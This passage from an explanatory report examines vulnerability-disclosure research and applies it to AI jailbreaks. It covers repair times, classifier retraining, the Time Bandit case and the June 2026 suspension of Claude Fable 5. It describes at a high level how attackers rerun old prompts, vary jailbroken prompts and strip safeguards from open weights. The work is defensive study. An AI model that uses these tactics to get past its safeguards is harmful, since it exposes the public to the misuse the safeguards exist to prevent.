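Garrity is more dismissive of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find software flaws with AI. Anthropic had reported 23,019 findings, but Garrity could trace only 126 published CVEs to them, and attackers had used one. Based on these and other counts, Garrity concluded that the available evidence did not justify the hype about AI-assisted discovery. But attacks should also be rare if the project was working, since it aims to get flaws fixed before attackers find them. Most of the findings were also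 not public, so attackers could not read about them.

All of these counts lag behind what AI models can do. Evidence of an attack often surfaces months later, and Garrity's data end in June 2026. A model may also be able to write an exploit in hours well before criminals routinely use it that way, so xm4ch1ne's chart marks the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model separately from observed attacks.

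## Does publishing a flaw speed up attacks, and does the answer carry over to AI?

Security researchers have argued for decades over what the finder of a software flaw should do with it. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes the flaw at once, even if no patch exists. Under limited disclosure, which includes coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker or a security organisation first and the public later. Critics of full disclosure say it helps attackers. Supporters answer that it also warns users, so they can protect themselves, and presses makers to repair the flaw. The main studies of the question cover ordinary software and don't separate flaws that an update introduced from those present at release.

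Ideally, everyone would install the patch before any attacker heard of the flaw. Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra, who ran several of the studies, explain in a post for the LSE Business Review why this isn't possible. There is no clear line between the people who should know and those who shouldn't, and the flaw is hard to keep secret once its finder has told anyone. Patches take a long time to reach every affected system, and an attacker may already have found the flaw.

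### Attacks before publication

Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, looked for flaws that attackers had exploited before they became public. They worked at the antivirus company Symantec, which had records of the program files that consenting customers had downloaded on 11 million computers since February 2008. After a flaw became public, Symantec wrote signatures, patterns that let its software recognise files exploiting the flaw. Bilge and Dumitras took the files that matched and searched the download records for them. If a customer had downloaded any of them before the flaw became public, they counted the flaw as a zero-day.

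Bilge and Dumitras found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, for between 19 days and 30 months. Eleven of them were not previously known as zero-days. They report a mean of 312 days and a median of eight months, but the dates in their table give about 360 days and nine months. The true times may well be longer, because the records don't cover attacks before February 2008. Most of the attacks were small, with 15 of the 18 flaws affecting fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers.

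Public records would have suggested that attacks began much later than they did. A public database listed when exploit code appeared for four of the flaws, always within a day of disclosure, but attackers had already been using all four for at least eight months.

The method also missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's analysts already knew about. Some of those attacks came through websites or documents, which the download records didn't cover, and others used files that changed too often for the search to match.

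Once the 18 flaws were public, attacks on them increased by a factor of 2 to 100,000. But Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of the malicious files before disclosure and detections by Symantec's antivirus software afterwards. This change of method could explain a doubling, but hardly the largest increases. They also had no comparison group of flaws that stayed secret, so they could not tell how much attacks would have grown without disclosure.

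Attackers may also hurry when they expect a flaw to become public. In 2011 someone broke into the security company RSA with a file that exploited an unpublished flaw. Bilge and Dumitras report that attackers sent the same file to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw was disclosed, apparently to use it while it still worked.

### Full disclosure against limited disclosure

To tell whether the finder should have told the maker first, researchers need to compare flaws that became public in different ways, because a before-and-after count can't show this. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, made this comparison using 2.4 billion alerts from the intrusion detection systems of 960 firms. These systems watch a firm's network traffic for the signatures of known attacks. According to Bhattacharya's summary of the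 paper, the alerts date from 2006 and 2007, and the researchers used three kinds of statistical model to study how attacks spread, when each firm was first at risk and how many attacks there were.

Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the firms. It also raised the risk that a firm would face its first attack on any given day. These effects were greater in periods when finders reported many flaws, and Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may choose times when security staff are busy. But the total number of attacks was about the same under both kinds of disclosure, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws both started and ended sooner. In their LSE post, the two researchers infer that firms had put protections in place earlier, which gave attackers less reason to continue, though the alerts record only the attacks.

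Ransbotham and Mitra's earlier paper, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2013), also covered 960 firms and found a slight decrease in attack volume. Both results suggest that disclosure had a small effect on the total number of attacks.

Mitra and Ransbotham's finding that the total stayed the same is compatible with the increases of up to 100,000-fold that Bilge and Dumitras found, because the two teams made different comparisons. Bilge and Dumitras compared attacks on a flaw before and after the public knew of it, while Mitra and Ransbotham compared two groups of flaws that all eventually became public. Publication can therefore greatly increase attacks on a flaw while a private warning to the maker beforehand makes little difference to the eventual total.

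Ransbotham (2008), in *Acquisition and Diffusion of Technology Innovation*, uses alerts from the same two years to estimate how much some related choices affect the risk of attack. Attackers had used 153 of the 1,252 flaws in this sample. Flaws that had a patch on the day of disclosure faced about half the risk of those that didn't. A patch can show attackers where a flaw is, but it also leaves them with fewer targets, and the second effect seems to have been larger here.

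The risk more than doubled if a signature was available at disclosure. Ransbotham takes this as some evidence that attackers learn how to exploit a flaw by studying the signature. A simpler explanation is that intrusion detection systems need a signature to recognise an attack, so when one existed from the start, they could record early attacks they would otherwise have missed.

Ransbotham also studied two programmes that paid finders for their reports. Flaws disclosed through these programmes produced about 27% fewer alerts. The risk of attack in the first week was about 73% lower for these flaws, but attackers had used only 39 flaws that early, so this figure is very uncertain. Over the whole period, the risk was not clearly lower. However, Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey later analysed two years of alerts in *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* and found that such programmes reduced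 the risk, spread and volume of attacks.

The effect also depends on what the finder publishes, because working exploit code is more useful to an attacker than a description of the flaw. Cyentia's *I once called vuln researchers NVPs are they MVPs instead* reports that attacks came an average of 47 days earlier when someone released exploit code before the patch. Some of that difference may exist because early attacks give researchers more reason to publish code without waiting for the patch.

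### Do makers repair published flaws sooner?

Supporters of full disclosure expect it to shorten the wait for a patch. In *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* (2004), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues set out to test how attackers and software makers respond to disclosure. Their later paper on makers alone, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), combined records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus. They found that makers were 137% more likely to patch a flaw because of disclosure, and that instant disclosure brought the patch almost 29 days sooner. Makers also patched severe flaws faster, and were slower with flaws that CERT/CC had not handled.

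A simple plot of data from the same researchers appears to contradict this. Shape of Code (2016) drew curves of how long public and private flaws went without a patch, using data from 2001 to 2003, and presented the result as a challenge to the belief that publicity makes vendors quicker. But the simple curves can mislead if finders tend to keep the worst flaws private. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publication saves ten days on every repair:

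| | Severe flaw | Mild flaw | Mix of 100 flaws | Mean repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported privately | 40 days | 100 days | 80 severe, 20 mild | 52 days |
| Published | 30 days | 90 days | 20 severe, 80 mild | 78 days |

The published flaws appear to take 26 days longer to repair, even though publication made every repair faster. This kind of distortion is plausible because Arora and colleagues found that makers patch severe flaws sooner.

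Faster patches don't necessarily mean better software. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Rescorla (2005) looked for evidence that embarrassment pushes software makers to write more secure programs and found no good data for it. Arora and colleagues' result doesn't settle this, because it concerns the repair of existing flaws.

Finders can also press makers to fix a flaw without publishing it at once. Google tells makers that it will release details of a flaw within 90 days of notifying them, with a few exceptions, according to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*. This gives the maker time to prepare a patch but doesn't let it delay indefinitely.

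### How a hosted model differs

There seems to be no comparable study of jailbreaks, so the software results can help only where the two situations are alike. Hosted models differ from installed software in several ways that affect the exposure window.

| Difference | Installed software | Hosted model | Likely effect on the exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Each user installs a patch | The developer changes the service for everyone | Much shorter |
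| Information in a fix | Attackers can study the patch | Attackers can only probe for changes | Somewhat shorter |
| Records of attacks | Spread across customers' systems | In the developer's logs | Shorter, if staff search them |
| Attempts | Often need a target and working code | Need only a prompt | Shorter if finders report, longer if they hide |
| Results | Often repeatable | Vary from run to run | Longer |
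| News of changes | Makers usually announce patches | Developers often say nothing | Longer after a regression |
| Reach of a fix | Usually corrects the faulty code | May stop one prompt and miss its variants | Longer |

The biggest advantage hosted AI models have over software installed on users' computers is that the developer can repair them centrally, leaving no unpatched copies in use. Installed software stays exposed until every vulnerable computer has the patch, and 58% of the signatures linked to the 18 flaws Bilge and Dumitras studied were still detecting attacks when they wrote. Downloadable models such as gpt-oss can't be repaired centrally either.

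Central repair also weakens the argument that publishing a flaw lets users protect themselves. A firm that hears of a flaw in its software can install a temporary protection or switch the program off. But when a model's safeguard fails, the people at risk often aren't its users. A woman whom Grok had undressed in a photograph could not have repaired Grok, even if she had heard of the weakness on the first day. A warning is of some use to businesses that build products on a model, because they can add their own filters or change models.

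With installed software, attackers can compare the program before and after a patch, find the flaw and attack anyone who hasn't updated. The developer of a hosted model gives them no patch to compare, so they have to infer how a fix works from the model's replies. But they can run a collection of old prompts every day and quickly learn which have stopped working and, after a regression, which have started working again. Outsiders who want to help can run the same test, and their reports would shorten the exposure window.

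The developer could also use its logs to estimate how long people had used a jailbreak before anyone reported it, which outsiders can't do. After learning of the jailbreak, staff could search past conversations for it, much as Bilge and Dumitras searched old downloads. Anthropic did something similar when it reviewed recent usage after the claim against Fable 5, but it was looking for dangerous help rather than the first use of a method. A search for exact wording would miss rewritten prompts, just as Bilge and Dumitras missed files that kept changing.

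Trying to get past a model's safeguards takes little effort, so both attackers and testers can find a gap sooner. An early discovery shortens the exposure window if the finder reports the gap or discusses it publicly. If the finder hides it, people can abuse the gap for longer before the developer learns of it.

Jailbreak reports are harder to confirm when the same prompt gives varying results. Suppose a jailbreak works once in 20 attempts on average. A developer who tries the reported prompt ten times has a 60% chance of seeing only refusals, and may dismiss the report. An attacker who tries it 100 times has a 99% chance of at least one success. Ten refusals in a row after a repair are likewise poor evidence that the fix works.

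Unannounced changes should lengthen the exposure window after a regression, because outsiders don't know they have a reason to look for flaws. For the same reason, there may be fewer attacks per day during that window. Announcing a coming fix is also risky, because people with a working jailbreak may use it heavily while they can, as RSA's attackers apparently did.

Software fixes can also be incomplete. Bilge and Dumitras cite a study suggesting that over 10% of security patches contain bugs. A model is harder to repair because there is usually no single line of code to correct. Training it to refuse one prompt doesn't guarantee it will refuse a reworded version, and the exposure window ends only when the fix covers both. A broader fix may also block harmless requests, so the developer has a reason to be cautious.

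### Which findings carry over

Attackers can probably use a flaw in an AI model quietly for months, as they can with other software. The slow spread of the Anarchy prompts suggests this. Bilge and Dumitras's figure of roughly ten months doesn't apply to AI, because developers change hosted models often and a change may close a gap by accident.

Mitra and Ransbotham found that full disclosure brings attacks sooner and to more targets. This should hold for AI, and the effect may well be stronger. A software notice often describes a flaw without giving the means to exploit it, so an attacker still has to write code. Someone who posts a full jailbreak gives readers a finished method that they can paste into a chat, which is closer to releasing exploit code before a patch. Revealing only which subject a model has stopped refusing would help attackers less, but it would still be a useful hint because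 each attempt takes little effort.

Their finding that the total number of attacks stays the same is much less likely to hold for AI. In their data, attacks started sooner after full disclosure but also ended sooner, probably because hundreds of firms had protected themselves. But only the developer can repair a hosted model. If the developer already knows about the jailbreak and is working on a fix, publishing it gives more people the method without giving anyone else a way to stop it.

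Public pressure probably speeds up repairs, but Arora and colleagues' 29-day figure can't apply to a service whose developer can fix a fault within days. With the ChatGPT bug, the prospect of publication may have been enough pressure. xAI, however, took 15 days to place any limit on Grok's image editing, despite the public outcry.

Whether publishing a jailbreak reduces misuse therefore depends mainly on how quickly the developer acts on private reports. Suppose ten people are using a jailbreak, and publishing it would raise the average number of users to 500 but bring a fix in a day, for a total of 500 user-days of misuse. If a private report would bring a fix in four days, reporting privately would lead to only 40 user-days. If the developer would ignore the report for 100 days, reporting privately would lead to 1,000 user-days, and publishing would be less harmful.

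## How long does a known jailbreak keep working?

A developer can sometimes build a block for a new jailbreak within hours of learning about it, but deploying the block can take days, and users may get around it with a slightly different prompt. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimated that the company could often fix a jailbreak in 1 to 10 days by adjusting its classifiers, but that one exposing a fundamental weakness could take weeks to months. No developer seems to publish regular figures on how long its repairs actually took.

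Most of the evidence concerns new techniques and persistent weaknesses. A failure introduced by an update can be quicker to fix, because the developer may be able to restore the previous version. xAI ended Grok's July 2025 failure by removing the faulty update.

### The steps of a repair

The developer first has to notice the jailbreak, and nobody can predict how long that will take. Developers learn of jailbreaks from outside reports, public posts and their own monitoring. Anthropic runs a second set of classifiers over past conversations. These classifiers can be slower and more powerful than the live ones because no user is waiting for an answer. Anthropic also pays contractors to watch public forums and black markets.

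Staff then reproduce the jailbreak and collect examples of it. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff at Sangfor, a Chinese company that sells a safety classifier to businesses, spend about two hours confirming a new threat and preparing at least 30 examples.

To block the jailbreak, the developer usually retrains a classifier on examples like these, then checks that the new classifier catches the jailbreak without blocking too many harmless requests. In one of Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 21.5% of harmless graduate-level biology questions after retraining, up from 17.9%.

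After release, the developer has to watch for variants of known jailbreaks. Anthropic reports that US and British government testers built an automated system that developed a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. An attacker could do the same with any weak jailbreak that still works after a fix.

| Step | Anthropic's estimates, 2025 | Sangfor's figures, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | No figure | Not counted |
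| Reproduce | No figure | About 2 hours of staff time |
| Block | 30 to 40 minutes | About 14 hours, sometimes 8 more |
| Check | 1 to 2 hours | Included above |
| Release | Days in some cases | Release review not counted |
| Watch for variants | Continuous | Continuous |

Sangfor's system spends five of its 14 hours writing about 4,000 training examples, three checking them and six training the classifier, nearly all without human help. Including staff time, a repair takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 when people did most of the work. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over. Sangfor reported these figures itself, and it measures repair time from when staff confirm a threat, which may be long after someone first used it.

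Repairing a safeguard doesn't always make it block more harmless requests. In a test on role-play prompts, the classifier Sangfor was using in March 2026 blocked 67% of the harmless ones. The version retrained for this threat blocked 1.7% of them and caught slightly more of the harmful ones. Its training examples included harmless requests in the same style, so it could not learn to treat the style as a sign of harm.

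A repair can, however, weaken the safeguards elsewhere. Sangfor scores each version out of 100, counting missed harmful requests and wrongly blocked harmless ones. It releases a new version that scores at least 95 on the new threat and has lost no more than 5 points on any earlier one. Because each version is compared only with the previous one, the score on an earlier threat could fall by up to 15 points over three updates without breaking the rule. Ming and colleagues report no drop that large. On a test based on a published attack, the score for the first jailbreak technique they had repaired moved between 91.7 and 97.3 over the following updates, with no clear trend.

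### One example of each attack

Anthropic's quick retraining follows a method that Peng, Michael and colleagues proposed in *Rapid Response* (2024). They argued that developers should aim to block a whole family of jailbreaks soon after seeing a few examples, because attackers kept breaking every new defence. A language model writes many variations on each example, and the developer trains the defence on those.

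Peng and colleagues tested five such defences against six families of attack on three models, each protected by a classifier that checked requests. The best defence was to retrain the classifier on one successful example from each family, together with variations generated by a model. Further attacks of the same kind then succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and variants the classifier had not seen succeeded less than 1/15 as often. Refusals of ordinary requests rose only slightly. Most of the improvement depended on the generated variations. Without them, about 12% of all the attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when the model attempted 1,000 variations per family.

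The study counted examples rather than hours, so it doesn't give a repair time. It also assumed that someone had already recognised the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues warn that the approach may be inadequate where a single answer can do great harm, because the defence learns only from attacks that have worked. The researchers also prepared the unseen variants in advance, whereas a real attacker could keep changing a prompt until it got past the repaired classifier.

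Anthropic later tried the method on about 16,000 prompts from its own red-teaming, sorted by date. Training on variations of the earlier half cut the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%. This test is closer to a real repair, because the later prompts came from people who were still developing their attacks. But they were attacking the old classifier and had no chance to adapt to the new one.

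Other researchers have tried to make classifiers adapt with less human help. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that LlamaGuard, a widely used fixed classifier, caught 72% of plainly worded harmful requests, but only 50%, 20% and 12% of those that used three jailbreaks absent from its training. AdaptiveGuard's classifier instead retrains when it meets prompts that look unusual. Ming and colleagues, who had built a competing system, tested it on six new threats and found that it never reacted to two kinds of misinformation that looked like ordinary traffic, so it did not retrain to catch them.

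### How fast a detector goes out of date

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when nobody updates a jailbreak detector. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated from February to December 2023. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from Shen and colleagues' collection of online posts, which Piet's team relabelled, largely by hand, to remove prompts that worked for only one purpose.

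The other 3,000 are simulated uses of just 76 prompts from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues recovered the votes from 188 archived copies of the site and drew ten jailbreaks for each day. Each draw was equally likely to simulate a novice or an experienced user. Novices favoured prompts with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), while experienced users favoured prompts whose net votes were rising fastest. The researchers then paired each jailbreak with a different harmful request.

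Votes measure what people liked, which may differ from what they used. The team also treated a prompt as new on the day its net votes peaked, so the data omit the earlier period when fewer people knew of it. The study therefore can't show how quickly a detector would catch a jailbreak that is still spreading and that few people know about.

A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Piet and colleagues compared it with two detectors they retrained every week. One learned from correct labels for all the new prompts, which would be far too expensive in practice. The other learned from labels it had given the new prompts itself.

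| Detector | Jailbreaks caught with 1% false alarms | Jailbreaks caught with 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on correct labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

The false alarm rate is the share of harmless queries that the detector flags. Because jailbreaks are rare, even a 0.1% rate can mean that most flags are mistakes. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day and one in 10,000 is a jailbreak. The retrained detector would catch 997 of the 1,000 jailbreaks but also flag about 10,000 harmless requests, so about ten of every eleven flags would be wrong.

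Retraining without human labels worked only when the detector started out well trained. When Piet and colleagues trained the detector on a week of labelled data instead of a month and allowed a 0.3% false alarm rate, weekly retraining raised the share of jailbreaks it caught from 95.5% to 97.3%. Retraining every two months brought no improvement.

These results probably overstate how well retraining works, because the same 76 prompts kept reappearing with new requests attached and the researchers assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. The average can also hide a serious gap, since a detector that misses 5.5% of jailbreaks overall might miss one popular new prompt every time.

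The weekly retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the successful attempts from two kinds of automatically generated attack that were not in the data. A second method caught 51% and 79%. It takes a prompt that drew a harmful answer, swaps in ten other harmful requests and checks whether a small model answers those too. This shows whether the prompt is a universal jailbreak, even if its wording is unfamiliar. Its 1% false alarm rate is too high for automatic retraining, so Piet and colleagues suggest using the method to point human analysts to new threats.

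### Blocking a prompt and closing the weakness

A developer can block a prompt circulating online without fixing the weakness it exploits. Timm and colleagues adapted most of FAR.AI's building blocks instead of copying them, because they expected developers to have patched the exact prompts in wide circulation. The underlying methods still broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team did not report how much worse exact copies would have done. The prompt that stayed online for over 240 days in 2023 suggests that developers don't catch every copy.

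The two jailbreaks in the CERT Coordination Center's notice of April 2025 worked with almost the same wording on several companies' services, which suggests that the services shared a weakness. The centre had told most of the companies on 6 March, 50 days before it published the notice, but it told X only 17 days before. According to the notice, various companies had changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but it doesn't give dates. DeepSeek replied that it considered the problem a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in its system's architecture. A company that takes this view may settle for blocking the wording.

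Fixing the weakness can require a redesign. Anthropic used to check requests and answers with separate classifiers, and some jailbreaks got through because the answer looked harmless on its own. The company replaced the pair with a single classifier that checks each answer together with the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later system that adds less than a fortieth as much computation as that classifier. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nobody found a universal jailbreak that consistently drew highly detailed answers to all the target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

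Some weaknesses may have no quick fix. Anthropic's draft severity scale lets staff raise a jailbreak's rating if it exploits a fundamental ability of the model that would take a long time to patch.

### Time Bandit

The "Time Bandit" jailbreak shows how incomplete the public record of a repair can be. SC Media reports that Dave Kuszmar discovered it in ChatGPT in November 2024 and tried without success to reach OpenAI directly. He then reported it through CERT/CC. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) lists 16 December 2024 as the date CERT/CC contacted OpenAI and 30 January 2025 as the date it published the notice.

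CERT/CC's message therefore came two to six weeks after the discovery, and publication followed 45 days after the message. The notice says that OpenAI had mitigated the jailbreak but doesn't say when.

The safeguards seem to have worked only in part. When CERT/CC tested the jailbreak, ChatGPT removed the prompt, stated that it violated the usage policies, and then answered it anyway. heise online's *ChatGPT* reports that journalists at BleepingComputer could still use the method with small changes after OpenAI replied. If so, the jailbreak kept working in some form for at least two months after Kuszmar found it. The total time it worked is unknown, because neither the start date nor the end date is public.

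### What developers publish about repair times

Companies sometimes publish the repair time for a particular flaw. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI systems, reported them, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The flaws could have let an attacker take over the user's session, so this figure doesn't show how long it takes to fix a jailbreak that draws out harmful answers. Companies also have more reason to publicise fast repairs than slow ones.

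The same OpenAI post describes work with the UK AI Security Institute from May to August 2025 on safeguards against biological misuse. The institute tested the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them and the institute tested again, with meetings about once a week. The institute made more than a dozen detailed reports. Some described configuration faults in OpenAI's products that let harmful content pass without triggering moderation. Retraining a classifier can't fix these faults, since the content never triggers the classifier. OpenAI doesn't say how long it took to fix any of the reported problems.

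Anthropic has published a forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks for its best-protected subjects would be available on at most 10% to 20% of days, or about 37 to 73 days a year. If each one took five days to fix, the forecast would allow for about 7 to 15 such jailbreaks a year. Outsiders could check the forecast if Anthropic published the dates on which these jailbreaks appeared and stopped working.

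Knowing how long repairs actually take would also help developers judge risk. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) set out how a developer might argue that its safeguards are good enough. Their hypothetical developer retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks. It also has to show that the risk would stay acceptable for a month even if the safeguards suddenly stopped working, because a larger correction might take that long. They call the month an arbitrary placeholder, and a developer with good records of its repair times could use its own figure instead.

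### Weights that nobody can recall

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it, the developer can't fix the copies people have downloaded. A known jailbreak can keep working on those copies indefinitely, because people can keep the old version when the developer releases a safer one. They can also run the model without any classifier and retrain it until it stops refusing. A company that hosts the model may add its own safeguards, but these protect only its own service.

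Solid figures are hard to find on how soon after a model's release people make modified versions that no longer refuse harmful requests. Jailbreaks can come quickly. Pliny announced one for gpt-oss on the day OpenAI released it, and Peng and colleagues note that people publicly broke representation rerouting within hours of its release. This defence changes the model's internal workings to prevent harmful answers. Neither case shows when a modified version appeared. Measuring that delay would mean comparing the model's release date with the upload date of the first modified version, and it would still miss versions that people kept to themselves.

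Anthropic considers a similar danger for its own models, whose weights it keeps secret. A thief could steal them and distribute a version without safeguards. The company thinks this is unlikely, partly because it would expect to notice such a version and act to shut it down. A developer that publishes its weights can't count on noticing and shutting down such versions, because it has given everyone the means to make them.

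Clymer and colleagues leave published weights out of their example. They mention a different argument for releasing weights, that open models could offset their danger by making society more resilient. That argument doesn't depend on repair times, but it requires developers to judge the danger before release, while they can still withhold the weights.

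## What did the June 2026 shutdown of Claude Fable 5 show about judging a jailbreak?

The developer of a hosted model can stop every jailbreak at once by switching the model off. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing it, because the US government had placed the model under export controls in response to a reported jailbreak. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. Amazon's researchers found it in a newly released model, so it was a standing weakness, if it was a weakness at all.

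### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June | Amazon told White House officials about the jailbreak |
| 12 June | The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users |
| 26 June | The government approved the return of Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
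| 30 June | The government lifted the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned worldwide |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing for defensive security work. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government several times about its plan to release Fable 5, and that the government had not objected.

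Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic later confirmed that in one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw.

Two press accounts of how the finding reached the government differ slightly, but both could be true. On 18 June, Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding on an 11 June call with White House officials about something else. Axios reported that Amazon called officials that night to share the report, and that at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

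The events before those calls are harder to establish. Fortune wrote that Amazon "promptly notified" Anthropic but gave no date, so outsiders can't calculate the reporting lag. The early coverage also didn't settle why Amazon was testing the model. An earlier 14 June report in Fortune (2026) left open whether the White House had asked for the tests. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

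On the morning of 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government then phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without explaining it. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

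The report therefore reached the government within about two days of the release, and the model was offline roughly a day later. This failure ended faster than most of those in earlier sections because Anthropic withdrew the model before it had a fix.

### Two accounts of how serious it was

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's account on X. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5* reports that Sacks described the source as a highly credible partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government. Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the government then reluctantly imposed export controls.

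*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, states that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated and been "overly confident".

The strength of the charge that Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak depends on how long the company had to fix it. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that retraining and checking a classifier takes roughly two hours, and that release can take days. Ninety minutes was enough to withdraw the model but hardly enough to repair it. The charge would be stronger if officials had offered more time that morning, but neither side has published a record of the calls.

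According to Anthropic, the jailbreak revealed very little. In its statement of 12 June, the company wrote that the demonstration it had reviewed identified a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It repeated the comparison over the next two weeks, reporting that many weaker models could identify the same flaws, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic also reported that all eight models it tested, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could reproduce the one exploit that was demonstrated.

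Anthropic also asked an outside expert, Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, to review Amazon's report. She concluded that the researchers had got the model to do ordinary defensive work. Jeremy Kahn (2026), in Fortune, describes her review and an open letter in which about 100 security professionals called on the government to withdraw the controls. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Anthropic does not go that far, and says Mythos 5 does this more effectively than any other model.

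The review may have made the dispute worse. Kahn cites an unnamed source who told Axios that the administration regarded Moussouris as a political opponent. No one trusted by both sides had assessed the report before the government acted.

### What the comparison with weaker models can prove

Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what the model had produced, while the administration seems to have been more worried about what it might produce, since an official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On that view, any gap in Fable 5's safeguards is worrying because the model behind them is Mythos.

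Anthropic's tests are good evidence on the narrower question of whether this demonstration helped attackers. If eight other models can write it, an attacker gains nothing by getting it from Fable 5. But the flaws were simple and already known, so finding them could not show how far the technique would work. It might also draw out difficult flaws that only Mythos could find, or it might fail once the work became more obviously dangerous.

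Testers could settle this by using the technique on software with difficult, unpublished flaws and comparing the jailbroken Fable 5 with weaker models and with Mythos 5. If Fable 5 found no more flaws than the weaker models did, Anthropic would be right about the technique as well as about Amazon's examples. If it came close to Mythos 5, the administration's alarm would look much more reasonable. Neither side seems to have published such a test.

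Several other claims remain unverified:

- The news site Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of having already used the jailbreak. The Executive Brief notes that Semafor relied on unnamed sources and that the evidence for the suspicion was unclear.
- CNAS writes that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had reportedly jailbroken the model. Axios reported calls from other companies but not what they had found, and Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.
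- CNAS also repeats Anthropic's phrase "verbal evidence" as if nothing else supported the finding. Anthropic used it for what the government had provided. The company had separately reviewed a written report that it believed was the basis for the order.

### The new classifier

Anthropic worked with the government to train a safety classifier that targets the reported behaviour. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It says the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how many more.

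A block that works 99% of the time has about a 63% chance of letting through at least one of 100 independent attempts. That matters little if Anthropic is right that the resulting answers aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure also applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, and an attacker would try variants.

When the classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the flaws in Amazon's report. For those flaws, the fix therefore mostly changes which model finds them. The fix could still help if the technique would also have worked on harder flaws, but Anthropic says the technique did not expose any ability to find them. By the company's own account, the fix burdens ordinary programmers and protects against very little.

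Kahn quotes Moussouris's earlier warning that the problem "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. The new classifier shows that Anthropic could block the technique, but the extra false alarms support her point about defenders.

Tom's Hardware reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers judged the safeguards strong even though the order had treated them as inadequate. The two views are compatible, because safeguards that are strong overall can still have one serious gap.

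The 18 days between the order and its removal do not measure how long the repair took, because Anthropic has not said when the classifier was ready and was negotiating with the government over the same period. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

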